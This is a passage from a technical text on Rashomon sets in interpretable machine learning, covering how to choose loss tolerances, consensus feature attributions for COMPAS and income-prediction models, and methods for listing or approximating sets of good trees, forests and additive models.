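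Models with similar average loss can also make very different predictions for individuals. Coker, Rudin and King studied predictions of reoffending using all support vector machines within 5% of the lowest loss on 1,000 defendants. They then computed the range of predictions for ten other defendants at each COMPAS score. Of the ten with the highest score, nine could be predicted either to reoffend or not, depending on the model. The choice of model matters a great deal to those nine people, even though a 5% increase in average loss may not matter much to a court system. An analyst who explains individual decisions should therefore check how much the prediction varies within the set before calling a difference in loss negligible.

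### Two defendants and a 1% tolerance

Laberge's analysis of COMPAS shows how much can depend on a small percentage. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and published pairs in which a white defendant with a longer criminal record had a lower score than a Black defendant. In the pair Laberge examined, a 22-year-old Black man charged with a misdemeanour and with no prior offences had a score of 6 out of 10, while a 54-year-old white man charged with a felony and with three prior offences had a score of 3.

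Following Fisher and colleagues, Laberge fitted kernel ridge regressions to the COMPAS scores using seven features: age, race, sex, number of prior offences, severity of the charge, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Laberge trained one model with a Gaussian kernel and another with a polynomial kernel on 80% of the data, and tested both on the rest. The kernels are two ways of measuring how similar two defendants are. The test RMSE was 2.11 points for the Gaussian model and 2.12 for the polynomial one. The Gaussian model predicted a score of 4.9 for the younger man and 2.5 for the older man, so the gap to explain was 2.4 points.

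Laberge used the older man as the background and computed the attributions with integrated gradients. This method moves along a straight line from one person's features to the other's and assigns each feature its share of the change in the prediction. In the model with the lowest loss, the younger man's age and race raised his predicted score, while his lack of prior offences and the lesser charge lowered it. Someone who saw only this model could conclude that the younger man scored higher partly because he was Black.

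With the tolerance set at 1% of the lowest penalised loss, the conclusion about race no longer holds in every good model. Race has an attribution of zero in one of the models in the Rashomon set, so the explanation leaves it out. The younger man's age still raises the prediction in every good model and remains the most important feature, with an attribution of 3.4 in the loss minimiser. His lack of prior offences still lowers the prediction in every good model, with an attribution of −1.2. Only these two features remain in the diagram. The polynomial kernel gives nearly the same result.

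Laberge and colleagues' earlier draft used a tolerance of 2%, which limited the penalised loss to about 4.27. At this tolerance, some good models gave race a negative attribution, meaning that it narrowed the gap between the two men instead of widening it. Neither version gives a specific argument for its percentage. The good models disagree on the sign of race's attribution in both versions, but the later one is more informative because it shows that a 1% tolerance is enough to produce this disagreement.

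A tolerance of 1% is small in practical terms but large statistically. If the whole increase in loss were prediction error, the RMSE would rise from 2.11 to about 2.12, which is also the difference between the two kernels. In an ordinary regression on 5,000 defendants, however, the same tolerance would remove any sign with a t-statistic below about 7.1. That threshold does not carry over exactly to kernel ridge regression, but it suggests that race could have a clear statistical association with the scores and still drop out. The result therefore shows that a model can reproduce the scores almost as well without using race to explain the difference between these two men, but not that the association is weak or due to chance.

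Dong and Rudin reached a similar result when predicting a different outcome, whether each of 7,214 defendants from the same county would reoffend within two years. They found logistic regressions and decision trees that predicted well without relying on race, and race tended to be important only in models that relied less on prior criminal history.

None of these models is COMPAS. As Laberge and colleagues acknowledge in their draft, their models have seven features, while COMPAS may use as many as 137. Its developer does not publish the questionnaire answers, and a typical error of two points on a ten-point scale suggests that the missing information matters. One defendant in Coker, Rudin and King's sample had a score of 10 despite no prior offences. Their models rated his risk as low because they had no information about the content of his current charges, which included battery and tampering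 with a victim.

A substitute model may therefore use race because race is correlated with questionnaire answers missing from its data. It may also predict well without race even if COMPAS uses race or a close proxy. The agreement on age is strong evidence that age helps to reproduce the scores from the available data, but an auditor would need access to COMPAS to find out how it treats either man's age or race.

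### Testing a contradicting model on fresh data

Because the percentage rule gives no guarantee, Laberge recommends a further check in the 2024 version. If a model in the Rashomon set contradicts the loss minimiser on an important statement, the analyst compares the two models with a paired t-test on fresh data. If the contradicting model is significantly worse, its disagreement is a poor reason to abstain from the statement. In the COMPAS analysis, the model that gave race an attribution of zero passed this check because its test error was not significantly higher than the loss minimiser's at the 5% level.

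How much this tells us depends on the size of the fresh sample. Suppose the loss minimiser is close to the truth, the noise is normal, and the other model's expected squared error is higher by a small fraction r. The difference between the two losses on a single example then has a mean of r times the noise variance and a standard deviation of about 2√r times the noise variance. With n fresh examples, the expected t-statistic is therefore about

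½ √(n × r).

This calculation, which is not Laberge's, implies that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 500 fresh examples for an 80% chance of detecting a model that is 5% worse, and about 2,500 for one that is 1% worse. The COMPAS test set had about 1,400 defendants. If the model without race had a true squared error 1% above the loss minimiser's, the test would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the difference. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

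A Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models that contradict a given statement, and an analyst who tests many of them will probably find one that passes by luck. It is safer to choose one model in advance, the contradicting model with the lowest training loss. In linear regression, this is the model at the breaking tolerance. For the ranking of feature 2 above feature 3, its squared error is 4% above the lowest. With 500 fresh examples, the test would have about a 72% chance of showing that this model is worse. If it did, the analyst could reasonably restore the ranking, because every other model that contradicts it fits the training data worse.

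## Using the curve of surviving statements

A test on fresh data can correct a tolerance that is too high, but the analyst still needs a starting value. In their earlier draft, Laberge and colleagues found one by counting the statements that survive at each tolerance and looking for where the count stops falling quickly.

### Choosing the tolerance at a bend

The analyst starts at the lowest loss and raises the tolerance in small steps. At each step, they compute the share of surviving statements, averaged over all predictions. If the share drops steeply at first and then levels off, the analyst chooses a tolerance at the bend. Small increases beyond the bend change the explanations little, so the exact tolerance matters less there than on the steep part of the curve.

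Laberge and colleagues applied this procedure to additive models of house prices. The models describe a feature's effect with a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces, here of degree 1, 2 or 3. The degree-2 models lost statements most slowly as the tolerance grew. They set the tolerance at an excess error of 200 dollars, where the curve of surviving statements bends. They also argued that an error of this size is negligible, which justifies the tolerance better than the bend does because it concerns the quality of the models.

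The slower loss of statements is not in itself a reason to prefer degree 2, because a model class loses statements slowly when its good models can't differ much. A class with only one model would never lose any statements, even if that model predicted badly.

The draft contains a similar curve for random forests trained on the Adult-Income data to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On this curve, 54% of the possible statements survived at an error rate of 17%. It is hard to tell from the curve alone whether 17% is a reasonable limit, and Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that no tolerance is clearly right.

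The later version of this work appears in Laberge's thesis, *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment* (2024). The thesis no longer uses the curve to set the tolerance, only to check one set by a capture bound or a percentage of the lowest loss.

In the three-feature regression with 500 examples, the joint likelihood region gives an excess tolerance of 0.019. Halving or doubling this tolerance neither adds nor removes a statement, so the explanation doesn't depend on the exact value. But under the 5% rule, lowering the percentage to 3.9% would restore the ranking of feature 2 above feature 3. An analyst who uses the 5% rule should tell readers that this ranking nearly survived.

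### Stable explanations from poor models

A flat stretch of the curve means that the models joining the Rashomon set contradict none of the remaining statements, but those models may still be poor. In the three-feature regression, no statements remain above an excess of 0.190, so the curve stays flat from there on, even at 3.17, where a model that predicts the average outcome for everyone enters the set.

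The curve also does not reflect how much data the analyst has. In least squares, a breaking tolerance depends on the coefficients and on the variances and correlations of the features, but not on the number of examples. Suppose two analysts get the same estimates for the three-feature regression, one from 100 examples and the other from 5,000. Their curves are identical, so they would choose the same tolerance at the bend. With a noise variance of 1, however, the joint likelihood region gives an excess tolerance of 0.095 for 100 examples, at which two statements survive, and 0.0019 for 5,000 examples, at which all six survive.

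### How the plot moves the bend

Two people can look at the same curve and see the bend in different places. One common rule makes the choice mechanical. It scales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve, and selects the point on the curve that lies farthest below the line. In the three-feature regression, the answer depends on where the plot ends:

| Highest excess tolerance on the plot | Excess tolerance at the bend | Statements left out of 6 |
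|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.122 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.190 | 0 |

Each of these bends lies exactly where a statement stops holding. That statement would still hold at a slightly lower tolerance, so following the rule gives a value at which the explanation is particularly sensitive to small changes in tolerance.

Averaging over many predictions, as Laberge and colleagues do, gives a smoother curve, but the bend can still move depending on where the plot ends. Suppose the share of surviving statements halves with each percentage point of relative tolerance. The same rule then puts the bend at 1.8% if the plot ends at 5%, at 2.8% if it ends at 10%, and at 3.8% if it ends at 20%. The share surviving at the bend falls from 28% to 14% to 7%.

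The longest flat stretch of the curve depends on the scale of the axis, so looking for one instead of a bend does not solve the problem. On a linear axis, the longest flat stretch before the last statement disappears runs from 0.122 to 0.190, where only the sign of feature 1 remains. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.001, it runs from 0.002 to 0.040, where five statements remain.

The curve also varies from sample to sample. The ranking of feature 2 above feature 3 breaks at a tolerance of 4% of the lowest loss, but with another sample of 500 examples it could easily have broken anywhere between about 1% and 8%.

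### Choosing after seeing the statements

An analyst who has already seen the curve may also know which statements survive at each tolerance. Someone who wants to report that feature 2 matters more than feature 3 can choose any excess tolerance below 0.040 and justify it by pointing to the flat stretch there. They may do this in good faith, since it is natural to suspect that the tolerance is too high when an expected ranking is missing.

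Lowering the tolerance when a statement fails can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose two features clearly matter and are equally important in the population, so any ranking of them is false. In a least-squares regression with 500 examples and four coefficients, a relative tolerance of 5% would produce a false ranking in about one sample in a million. If the analyst uses 1% whenever no ranking survives at 5%, the rate rises to about 2.6%. If the analyst uses 0.5% instead of 1%, it rises to about 12%. The error rate is always that of the lowest tolerance the analyst is willing to use, even if the analyst reports only 5% in the published explanation.

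The simplest remedy is to fix the tolerance, or the rule for calculating it, before computing any explanations. An analyst who wants to use the curve can find its bend using one part of the data and explain models fitted to the rest. Splitting the data prevents the analyst from choosing a tolerance to suit the final statements, but it leaves less data for the explanation and does not show that the admitted models are good.

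An analyst who has fixed a capture bound in advance can safely raise the tolerance above it after seeing the results, for any reason, because any higher tolerance is also a capture bound. Lowering the tolerance below the bound loses the guarantee.

Alternatively, the analyst can publish the breaking tolerance of every statement and let readers apply their own limits. If the analyst also gives the lowest loss, the number of examples and the number of coefficients, readers can convert each breaking tolerance into a t-statistic. Readers can then easily spot a favoured ranking that survives only up to a tolerance of 0.2%.

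This takes more space than a single diagram. With 20 features, each prediction has 210 possible statements about signs and rankings, so most of the values would have to go into a data file. For models without an exact formula, the analyst can search for the lowest loss at which a model contradicts each statement. An analyst who has only checked a series of tolerances can report the largest one at which each statement survived and the smallest at which it failed.

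### Tolerances chosen for other purposes

Other studies also vary the tolerance to find a good value, but they measure different things. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* plots the number of models that qualify. The researchers trained 85 models from six families on each of two data sets, Californian house prices and wine ratings. On the house prices, the number of qualifying models levelled off at 16 once the relative tolerance reached about 10%. They chose 15% as a "stabilized midpoint" and used it for both data sets, although they show the curve only for the house prices. They describe the threshold as an "empirical selection".

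A flat model count guarantees stable explanations among the candidates, because statements can disappear only when new models join the set. But it is weak evidence of stability across the complete model classes. The candidates included four kinds of boosting model, apparently with four random seeds each, so the count of 16 probably means that every boosting model had qualified and that the next best family was much worse. Training a few more models of intermediate quality could have removed the flat stretch.

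A stable group of models suited the study, which tested whether SHAP and LIME explanations match how models behave. In one test, the researchers checked whether changing the feature with the largest attribution moved the prediction more than changing the feature with the smallest. They averaged the results over all the qualifying models, so one unusual model had little influence. But in a consensus explanation, that one model could remove a statement, so the analyst needs a better reason for including that model.

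Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, choose the tolerance that gives the most accurate predictions. Active learning saves on labelling costs by choosing which examples to label next. In their method, decision trees from the Rashomon set vote on each unlabelled example, and the researchers request a label where the vote is most divided. On Bar7, a data set about whether people accept a coupon for a bar, test accuracy rose until the excess tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. They recommend the tolerance at this peak or a slightly higher one, especially when labels are too scarce to set some aside for choosing it. Their main experiments on Bar7 used 0.020.

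These experiments started with only 32 labelled examples from Bar7. One more mistake raises a tree's training error by 0.031, which is more than the tolerance. A tree with one more mistake than the best tree can therefore qualify only if it is simpler, because the loss also penalizes complexity. The best tolerance may change as labels accumulate, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest repeating the search after each new label when there is enough computing power.

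Choosing the tolerance by accuracy makes sense for voting, because the trees' errors can partly cancel. But accurate combined predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation. In the earlier example with four neural networks, the average model had a lower test error than any single network but still ranked x2 above x1 without justification. The most accurate group of trees may also exclude the best-in-class model.

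Nguyen and colleagues also found that raising the tolerance increased the number of trees much faster than the number of distinct prediction patterns. Many of the added trees made exactly the same predictions as trees already in the set.

### Resampling the data

Even with a fixed tolerance, the Rashomon set can change drastically between samples. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* took 124 observations from an artificial problem and drew 500 data sets of the same size from them, with replacement. It then listed all the decision trees within the same excess tolerance for each data set. The number of trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. On one data set, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a tree can be good without using it. On another, the same variable's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good tree relies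 on it.

Their method, RID for short, combines the results from all the resampled data sets. For each one, it finds the Rashomon set and calculates the share of its models in which the importance of feature j is at most k. It then averages these shares over B resampled data sets:

RIDⱼ(k) = (1/B) Σ (models in R_b with importance at most k) / (models in R_b),

where R_b is the Rashomon set for data set b. For models with continuous parameters, volumes replace the counts. Calculating this for every k gives a full distribution of the feature's importance instead of a single range. With 738 resampled data sets, the estimate at any given k is within 0.05 of the value from infinitely many, with 95% confidence.

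The researchers used RID to look for genes associated with high levels of HIV in infected cells. LINC00486, a little-studied gene, had a 78.4% probability of an importance above zero, the highest of the 100 variables. Yet in 96.2% of the resampled data sets, the range of its importance over the good trees included zero. Requiring every good tree to rely on the gene would therefore nearly always have meant abstaining, whereas RID identified it as a promising candidate for further experiments.

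RID still requires the analyst to choose a tolerance, which determines which models count as good in each resampled data set. The researchers used excess tolerances from 0.01 to 0.1 on their artificial problems and 0.075 on the HIV data, but gave no general rule. The tolerance also affects the average, because RID gives equal weight to every tree in a set. Most models in a large Rashomon set tend to have losses close to the limit, so the distribution mainly describes the worst models that qualify.

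The researchers repeated an experiment on the four artificial problems with 0.75, 1 and 1.25 times the original tolerance. They checked how often the true importance of a variable, calculated on new data, fell within the main range of the RID. On the problem where the results varied most, it did so between 87.2% and 88.8% of the time, compared with 60.5% to 75.6% for a similar method without resampling.

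This is good evidence that resampling makes the ranges less sensitive to small changes in the tolerance. But the highest tolerance tested was only 1.67 times the lowest, while the original tolerances for the four problems differed by a factor of ten. The test also did not include the HIV data. Even if a wide range still contains the true importance, a probability such as the 78.4% for LINC00486 could change considerably with the tolerance.

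More data does not remove the dependence either. The researchers prove that for linear regression, with unlimited data and a true model that belongs to the class, the distribution of a coefficient moves farther from the true value as the tolerance rises. If the population has exactly the same coefficients as the three-feature regression, the true coefficient of feature 1 is 1.0. With unlimited data, RID would still spread that coefficient between 0.49 and 1.51 at an excess tolerance of 0.05, and between 0.77 and 1.23 at a tolerance of 0.01. Resampling accounts for differences between samples, but the remaining spread comes entirely from the tolerance.

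The same issue affects comparisons between data sets. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) uses RID to find the examples most responsible for a feature being more important in one data set than in another. Its definition of the Rashomon set also takes the tolerance as an input. If the two data sets have different lowest losses, the same excess tolerance is a different percentage of each loss, which could account for part of the difference in importance.

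An analyst can check how much the tolerance affects RID without repeating most of the work. On the full HIV data, listing the good trees and calculating their importances took about 52 minutes per resampled data set. If the analyst does this once for the highest tolerance they want to consider and stores each tree's loss, they can get the results for any lower tolerance by leaving out the trees whose loss is above the new limit.

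## When the set of good models can only be approximated

The Rashomon set of a linear regression has an exact formula, and a computer can list all the good decision trees if the trees are small enough. For most other model classes, including random forests and neural networks, an analyst can examine only some of the good models.

A statement can be true of every model the analyst examined but false in a good model that the search missed, so the explanation may include statements that the stated tolerance should rule out. The analyst can still be sure about abstentions if the examined models are all within the tolerance, because one good model that contradicts a statement is enough to remove it.

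### How easily a search misses a contradiction

At a tolerance of 5%, the three-feature regression loses the ranking of feature 2 above feature 3. The following figures assume 500 examples and a noise variance of about 1, and do not come from any of the cited works. They show how hard it can be to find a good model that reverses this ranking:

| How the analyst generates models | Share that are good and reverse the ranking | Models needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
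|---|---|---|
| Refit on the same data | None | Impossible |
| Refit on bootstrap samples | 1 in 400,000 | Over 1 million |
| Draw evenly from the Rashomon set | 1 in 120 | About 360 |
| Draw evenly, with 20 features | 1 in 210 million | About 630 million |
| Search for the lowest loss at which the ranking fails | All | 1 |

Refitting on the same data gives the same coefficients every time. Bootstrap refits vary, but their loss on the original data averages less than 1% above the lowest, so they rarely come near the 5% limit. Drawing evenly from the set reaches the limit, but rarely in the direction that reverses the ranking. Only the last method searches directly for a model that reverses the ranking. The row for 20 features assumes that the ranking breaks at the same tolerance as with three.

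### How to search a random forest

Each tree in a random forest has its own random seed, which determines which examples the tree learns from and which features it may use at each split. Laberge's method looks for extreme forests directly, in five steps:

1. Train 1,000 trees, and count the average of any selection of them as a possible forest. This gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 forests, or about 10³⁰¹.
2. For a given number m, consider every forest that contains at least m of the trees. A lower m gives a larger family.
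3. Bound the worst loss in this family. For each test example, sort the 1,000 predictions. The average of the m lowest and the average of the m highest are the most extreme predictions that any forest in the family can make. Take the larger of their two losses, and average the results over all N examples:

   ε⁺(m) = (1/N) Σ max{ ℓ(lowest prediction for xᵢ, yᵢ), ℓ(highest prediction for xᵢ, yᵢ) }.

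4. Choose the smallest m for which ε⁺(m) is at most the tolerance. Every forest in the family is then in the Rashomon set.
5. Sort the trees again, this time by their attributions, to find the lowest and highest attribution of each feature in the family.

The last step works because a forest's SHAP attribution is the average of its trees' attributions. Suppose six trees give a feature attributions of −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11. If a forest must have at least three trees (m = 3), the lowest possible attribution is the average of the three smallest values, 0.007. Adding a fourth tree can only raise this average, so the attribution is positive for every forest in the family. If m is 2, the lowest average is −0.005, and the feature drops out of the explanation. After settling the signs of two features' attributions, the analyst can compare the features by sorting the trees by the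 difference between the two attributions.

The method calculates each tree's attributions only once. In Laberge and colleagues' earlier draft, this took about an hour for 1,000 trees and 2,000 people.

The bound on the loss is safe but can be very loose, because it combines the worst predictions of different forests. Suppose three trees classify three people who all belong in the positive class. Each tree gives a different person a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.4. The full forest gives everyone 0.57 and makes no mistakes. A forest of any two trees makes one mistake, an error rate of 33%. Each pair is wrong about a different person, so the bound for m = 2 is 100%. With a tolerance of 40%, the method would examine only the full forest, although all three pairs are good models.

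### Predicting income with at least 815 trees

Laberge applied the method to the 1994 Adult-Income data on 48,842 people, using forests that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Laberge trained the trees on 80% of the records and measured errors on the rest. The reference model was the forest of all 1,000 trees. A capture bound with 99% confidence set the tolerance about three percentage points above that forest's error rate.

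The smallest m that met this tolerance was 815. At that value, there are at most about 300 people, out of nearly 9,800 in the test set, whom the full forest classifies correctly and some other forest in the family gets wrong.

With 500 people from the training data as the background, the gap had the same sign in all the forests for 90.8% of individuals. The others mostly had predictions close to the background average, and Laberge could explain all of them after changing the background to people with a high predicted income.

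The explanations of single predictions left out some features. For one person, the forests predicted a 0.30 to 0.50 probability of earning more than $50,000. The explanation omitted being self-employed because it lowered the prediction in the full forest but raised it in some others. It kept having no capital gains, which lowered the prediction in every forest.

The forests did, however, agree on a total order of all 12 features by global importance, with marital status first and race last. Laberge concludes that averaging over many people can hide disagreements about individuals. Averaging probably explains part of the agreement, but the way the method selects forests also makes agreement more likely.

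### Why the total order is weaker than it looks

Each forest in the family contains at least 815 of the same 1,000 trees, so any two share at least 630. This overlap, which Laberge's thesis does not discuss, leaves little room for disagreement. A forest can omit at most 185 trees, and omitting them turns a positive attribution negative only if they contribute more than the combined total of all 1,000. Their average attribution would have to be more than 5.4 times the overall average.

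The family also leaves out many forests that are probably good. A random selection of 300 trees would normally have almost the same error rate as all 1,000, but is too small to belong to the family. Laberge trained five separate collections of 1,000 trees and found that the share of surviving statements fell in nearly the same way in each. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular collection, but the method excludes smaller forests from all five, so the comparison doesn't show whether the result would hold if they were included.

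The check of global importance covered even fewer forests. Global importance here is the average absolute attribution, which is not linear in the model, so sorting the trees does not find its extremes. Laberge instead searched approximately for the forests that minimize and maximize each feature's importance and the difference in importance between each pair of features. This gives at most 156 forests, two for each of the 12 features and 66 pairs. The total order means that these forests agreed on the ranking, and Laberge acknowledges that this approach underestimates the diversity of the models.

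The capture bound does not automatically apply to these results either. It gives a 99% chance that the full Rashomon set contains the best forest that can be built from the trees, but that forest may have far fewer than 815 trees and so may not be among those examined. A statement about individual predictions that holds for every forest in the family must also hold for the best forest with at least 815 trees, because that forest is one of those examined. This conclusion is much narrower, but it holds at any tolerance and does not need the capture bound.

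The restriction matters most when someone wants to show that no good model relies on a feature. In the draft, where m was 798, Laberge and colleagues discuss a woman with a high income. In every forest, her predicted probability was below 0.2 and her gender had an attribution close to zero. They suggest that a company could argue in court that none of its models could have relied on her gender. That would follow only if all the company's models were forests of at least 798 of these trees.

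The opposite conclusion has a similar problem. In the 2024 experiment, every forest gave gender some global importance. Laberge suspects this is because training offers each split only a random selection of features, so a tree sometimes uses an irrelevant one. Forests trained without gender might predict just as well, but they are not among the candidates.

An analyst can look for missing forests by lowering m below the value that the bound allows. For each statement, sorting the trees identifies the forest that contradicts it most strongly or, if none does, comes closest to contradicting it. The analyst can then calculate that forest's actual error rate. If the forest contradicts the statement and its error rate is within the tolerance, the analyst should drop the statement. In the three-tree example, this check would show that each pair has an error rate of only 33%. The check can still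 miss good forests, because a forest that contradicts the statement less strongly may have a lower loss.

A set can also miss models because the tolerance is too low. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tested whether Rashomon sets of random forests contained all the models that its method for estimating variable importance needs. Without an allowance for sampling error, the sets left out necessary models at all six sample sizes on all four data sets. The missing models were above the tolerance, so a better search would not have added them. With the allowance, the sets contained every necessary model more often than the target rate required.

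### Listing every good tree

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm that finds the whole Rashomon set for sparse decision trees, which have few leaves. It works with features that have only two values. The loss is the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, and the tolerance is a percentage above the lowest loss.

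Ten such features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees with a depth of at most four, so TreeFARMS can't check them one by one. Instead, it calculates the loss each unfinished tree would have if all its unfinished branches made perfect predictions. If even that loss is above the tolerance, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. A tighter version of this bound also counts mistakes that are unavoidable because examples have identical features but different outcomes, and neither version discards a good tree.

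With a complete list of the good trees, Xin and colleagues could measure how much other methods miss, and they conclude that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the Rashomon set. On a small data set called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, sampling from a Bayesian tree model produced 488 distinct trees. Most trees from the alternative methods were not good enough to be in the Rashomon set. In one comparison, 196 of a random forest's 767 distinct trees were in the set.

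Some complete sets are too large to store. For the COMPAS data, a low penalty and a tolerance of 15% gave about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS can sample uniformly from such a set, and Xin and colleagues found that a 25% sample was usually enough to recover the full range of each feature's importance. If a statement is false for ten trees in the set, a 25% sample misses all ten about 6% of the time. But 25% of 10¹² trees is 250 billion, and a sample of one million would almost certainly miss all ten.

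The list is complete only for the yes-or-no questions that the analyst supplies. If the only question about age is whether a defendant is under 26, the list contains no trees that split at 24. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an algorithm that lists trees over continuous features exactly. The paper also offers a version that adds possible thresholds gradually and converges to the full set. An analyst can use this version to check whether statements still disappear as the thresholds become finer.

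*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that lists trees in order of increasing loss and can stop at a chosen tolerance or number of trees. If it stops early, the list still contains every tree with a lower loss than the last one, so the analyst can report exact consensus at a slightly lower tolerance. The loss of the first tree that contradicts a statement also determines the statement's breaking tolerance.

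*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set of good sparse trees using far less time and memory than exact methods. It regularly recovers almost all of the set but doesn't guarantee finding every tree. This is very good for estimating averages, but a consensus statement must hold in every good tree. A method that finds 99.9% of 100 million trees still misses 100,000, any of which might contradict the statement. A useful test is to run both an exact and an approximate method on a smaller problem, such as one with fewer features, and compare the statements that hold in all the trees each method finds, instead of the number of trees.

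Tree counts also include duplicates, which add no disagreement. If an outcome is positive only when two conditions are both true, a tree can check either condition first and make the same predictions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) converted the trees in several Rashomon sets to a standard logical form and found that a substantial number were duplicates in this sense.

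### Fitting an ellipsoid inside the set

Additive models for classification have no exact formula for their Rashomon set. Zhong, Chen and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. Their models divide each feature into intervals and assign each interval a coefficient. Once the intervals are fixed, the Rashomon set is convex, so any weighted average of two good models is also good.

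They start with an ellipsoid based on the curvature of the loss around the best model. They then adjust its centre and shape to make it as large as possible, with a heavy penalty when sampled models exceed the tolerance. If Q is the matrix that describes the final ellipsoid and w_c is its centre, a weighted sum of coefficients aᵀw ranges over

aᵀw_c ± √(aᵀQ⁻¹a).

This has the same form as the exact range for linear regression, so an analyst can check signs and rankings in the same way.

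Almost all models inside the ellipsoid are within the tolerance, but some good models lie outside the ellipsoid. Zhong and colleagues found that enlarging it included more good models but also more bad ones. Ellipsoids fitted to models from bootstrap samples did worse at the same volume, because those models were often too similar to show the shape of the Rashomon set.

Even a large loss of volume may matter little. If an ellipsoid in 50 dimensions is 5% too short in every direction, it contains less than 8% of the correct volume, but the ranges of the attributions are only 5% too narrow. Only statements that were already close to failing would be wrongly accepted.

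The ellipsoid can reveal disagreements that don't show up in a single model. In data on intensive-care patients, the best model's risk curve dipped suddenly in one narrow interval of a measure of lung function. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, while some of the others jumped upwards there. Only three of the 24,508 patients fell in that interval, so the shape of the curve there barely affected the loss.

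To check a surviving statement, an analyst can start from the model on the edge of the ellipsoid where the statement comes closest to failing, keep moving outward in the same direction, and calculate the actual loss along the way. If the statement fails before the loss exceeds the tolerance, the ellipsoid leaves out a good model that contradicts it. The analyst should also try other ways of dividing the features into intervals, because each ellipsoid covers only one. Zhong and colleagues can derive an ellipsoid for a simpler division from an existing one in under a millisecond, while fitting a new one takes 300 to 1,100 seconds.

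### Sampling near an existing model

A more general approach starts with any trained model and looks for good alternatives near it. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) leaves the original model unchanged and transforms its inputs. Each transformation gives a new model, which counts as good if its loss stays within the tolerance. The goal is a small collection of models with varied attributions, since a model with the same attributions as one already in the collection adds nothing to the explanation.

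*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, a later paper by the same authors, reports attribution ranges at least as wide as those from exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. This is strong evidence that the search is efficient. But no sample of sparse trees can have a wider range than the complete set at the same tolerance, so any wider range presumably comes from models outside that class. Even when the range for each feature is wide, the sample may still miss the models that reverse a particular ranking.

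The method guarantees that every model it accepts is within the tolerance, but not that it finds all the good ones. The models it can find depend on the starting model. For example, if the starting model is a linear regression with a coefficient of zero for feature 3, a transformation that only rescales each feature can't produce a model that uses feature 3. Repeating the search from several starting models, including some trained without an important feature, is a good way to look for good models that the first search missed.

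### Searching across settings and model classes

Automated machine learning tries many learning algorithms, each with many settings, such as the number of trees or the strength of a penalty. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) adapts this search to find all the settings that give good models instead of only the best one. Its algorithm predicts the loss of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the settings that most reduce its uncertainty about the lowest loss and about which settings are within the tolerance.

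With high probability, the algorithm provably classifies a finite list of candidate settings correctly, except those very close to the limit. This guarantee assumes that the losses follow the statistical model behind the predictions. In the experiments, the list contained 8,000 random settings for each learning algorithm. The guarantee does not cover settings missing from the list, or good models that no setting produces.

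Ewald and colleagues illustrated the second problem with a linear regression on 30 data points. They drew the full Rashomon set as an ellipse and marked the models they could obtain by changing the penalties in an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero. These models covered only part of the ellipse. Each penalty setting produces only the model that is best under that setting, but a contradiction may require a model that is not best under any of them.

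The search can still reveal differences that a complete list of good models from one class would miss. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of 5%, the good models included 178 boosting models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, along with models from the other classes. Ewald and colleagues scaled importance so that each model's most important feature scored 1. The feature recording whether a defendant had no prior offences scored near 0 or near 1 in most sparse trees found by TreeFARMS, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set.

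An analyst can test how much of the Rashomon set an approximate search misses by running it on a model class whose Rashomon set has an exact formula, such as linear regression. If the search keeps rankings that the formula rules out, it will probably also keep too many rankings in classes that have no formula.

### Retraining networks until no more statements fall

For neural networks, analysts often just train the same architecture many times and keep the networks that are good enough. This guarantees nothing about the rest of the class. If n independently trained networks all agree on a statement, the analyst can only estimate how often further training runs would contradict it. With 95% confidence, the share of contradicting networks among those that qualify is at most

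1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This limit is 53% for four networks and about 3% for the 99 networks that Müller and colleagues trained on the dry-bean data. It applies only to networks from the same training procedure and to a statement chosen in advance.

A common check is to keep adding models until no more statements disappear. The search is incomplete if statements are still disappearing, but they may stop only because the procedure keeps producing the same kinds of model. In the three-feature regression with 500 examples, about one bootstrap refit in six reverses the order of features 1 and 2, so that ranking soon disappears. The other five statements would almost certainly still hold after thousands more refits, but only four hold throughout the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 5%.

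The check is more informative if the new models come from a different procedure. In their draft, Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few networks to be as different from each other as possible, but leave the method to future work. For an important ranking, an analyst can also train a network to predict well while penalising it for agreeing with the ranking. If the resulting network is within the tolerance and reverses the ranking, the analyst should drop the ranking. If several attempts from different starting weights all fail to produce such a network, that is much better evidence for the ranking than the same number of ordinary training runs, but not proof, because the training may have missed one.

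## What to do when too few statements survive

The more thoroughly an analyst searches for contradicting models, the fewer statements are likely to survive. If almost none do, the analyst can try some remedies without lowering the tolerance. Which of them helps depends on what the good models disagree about.

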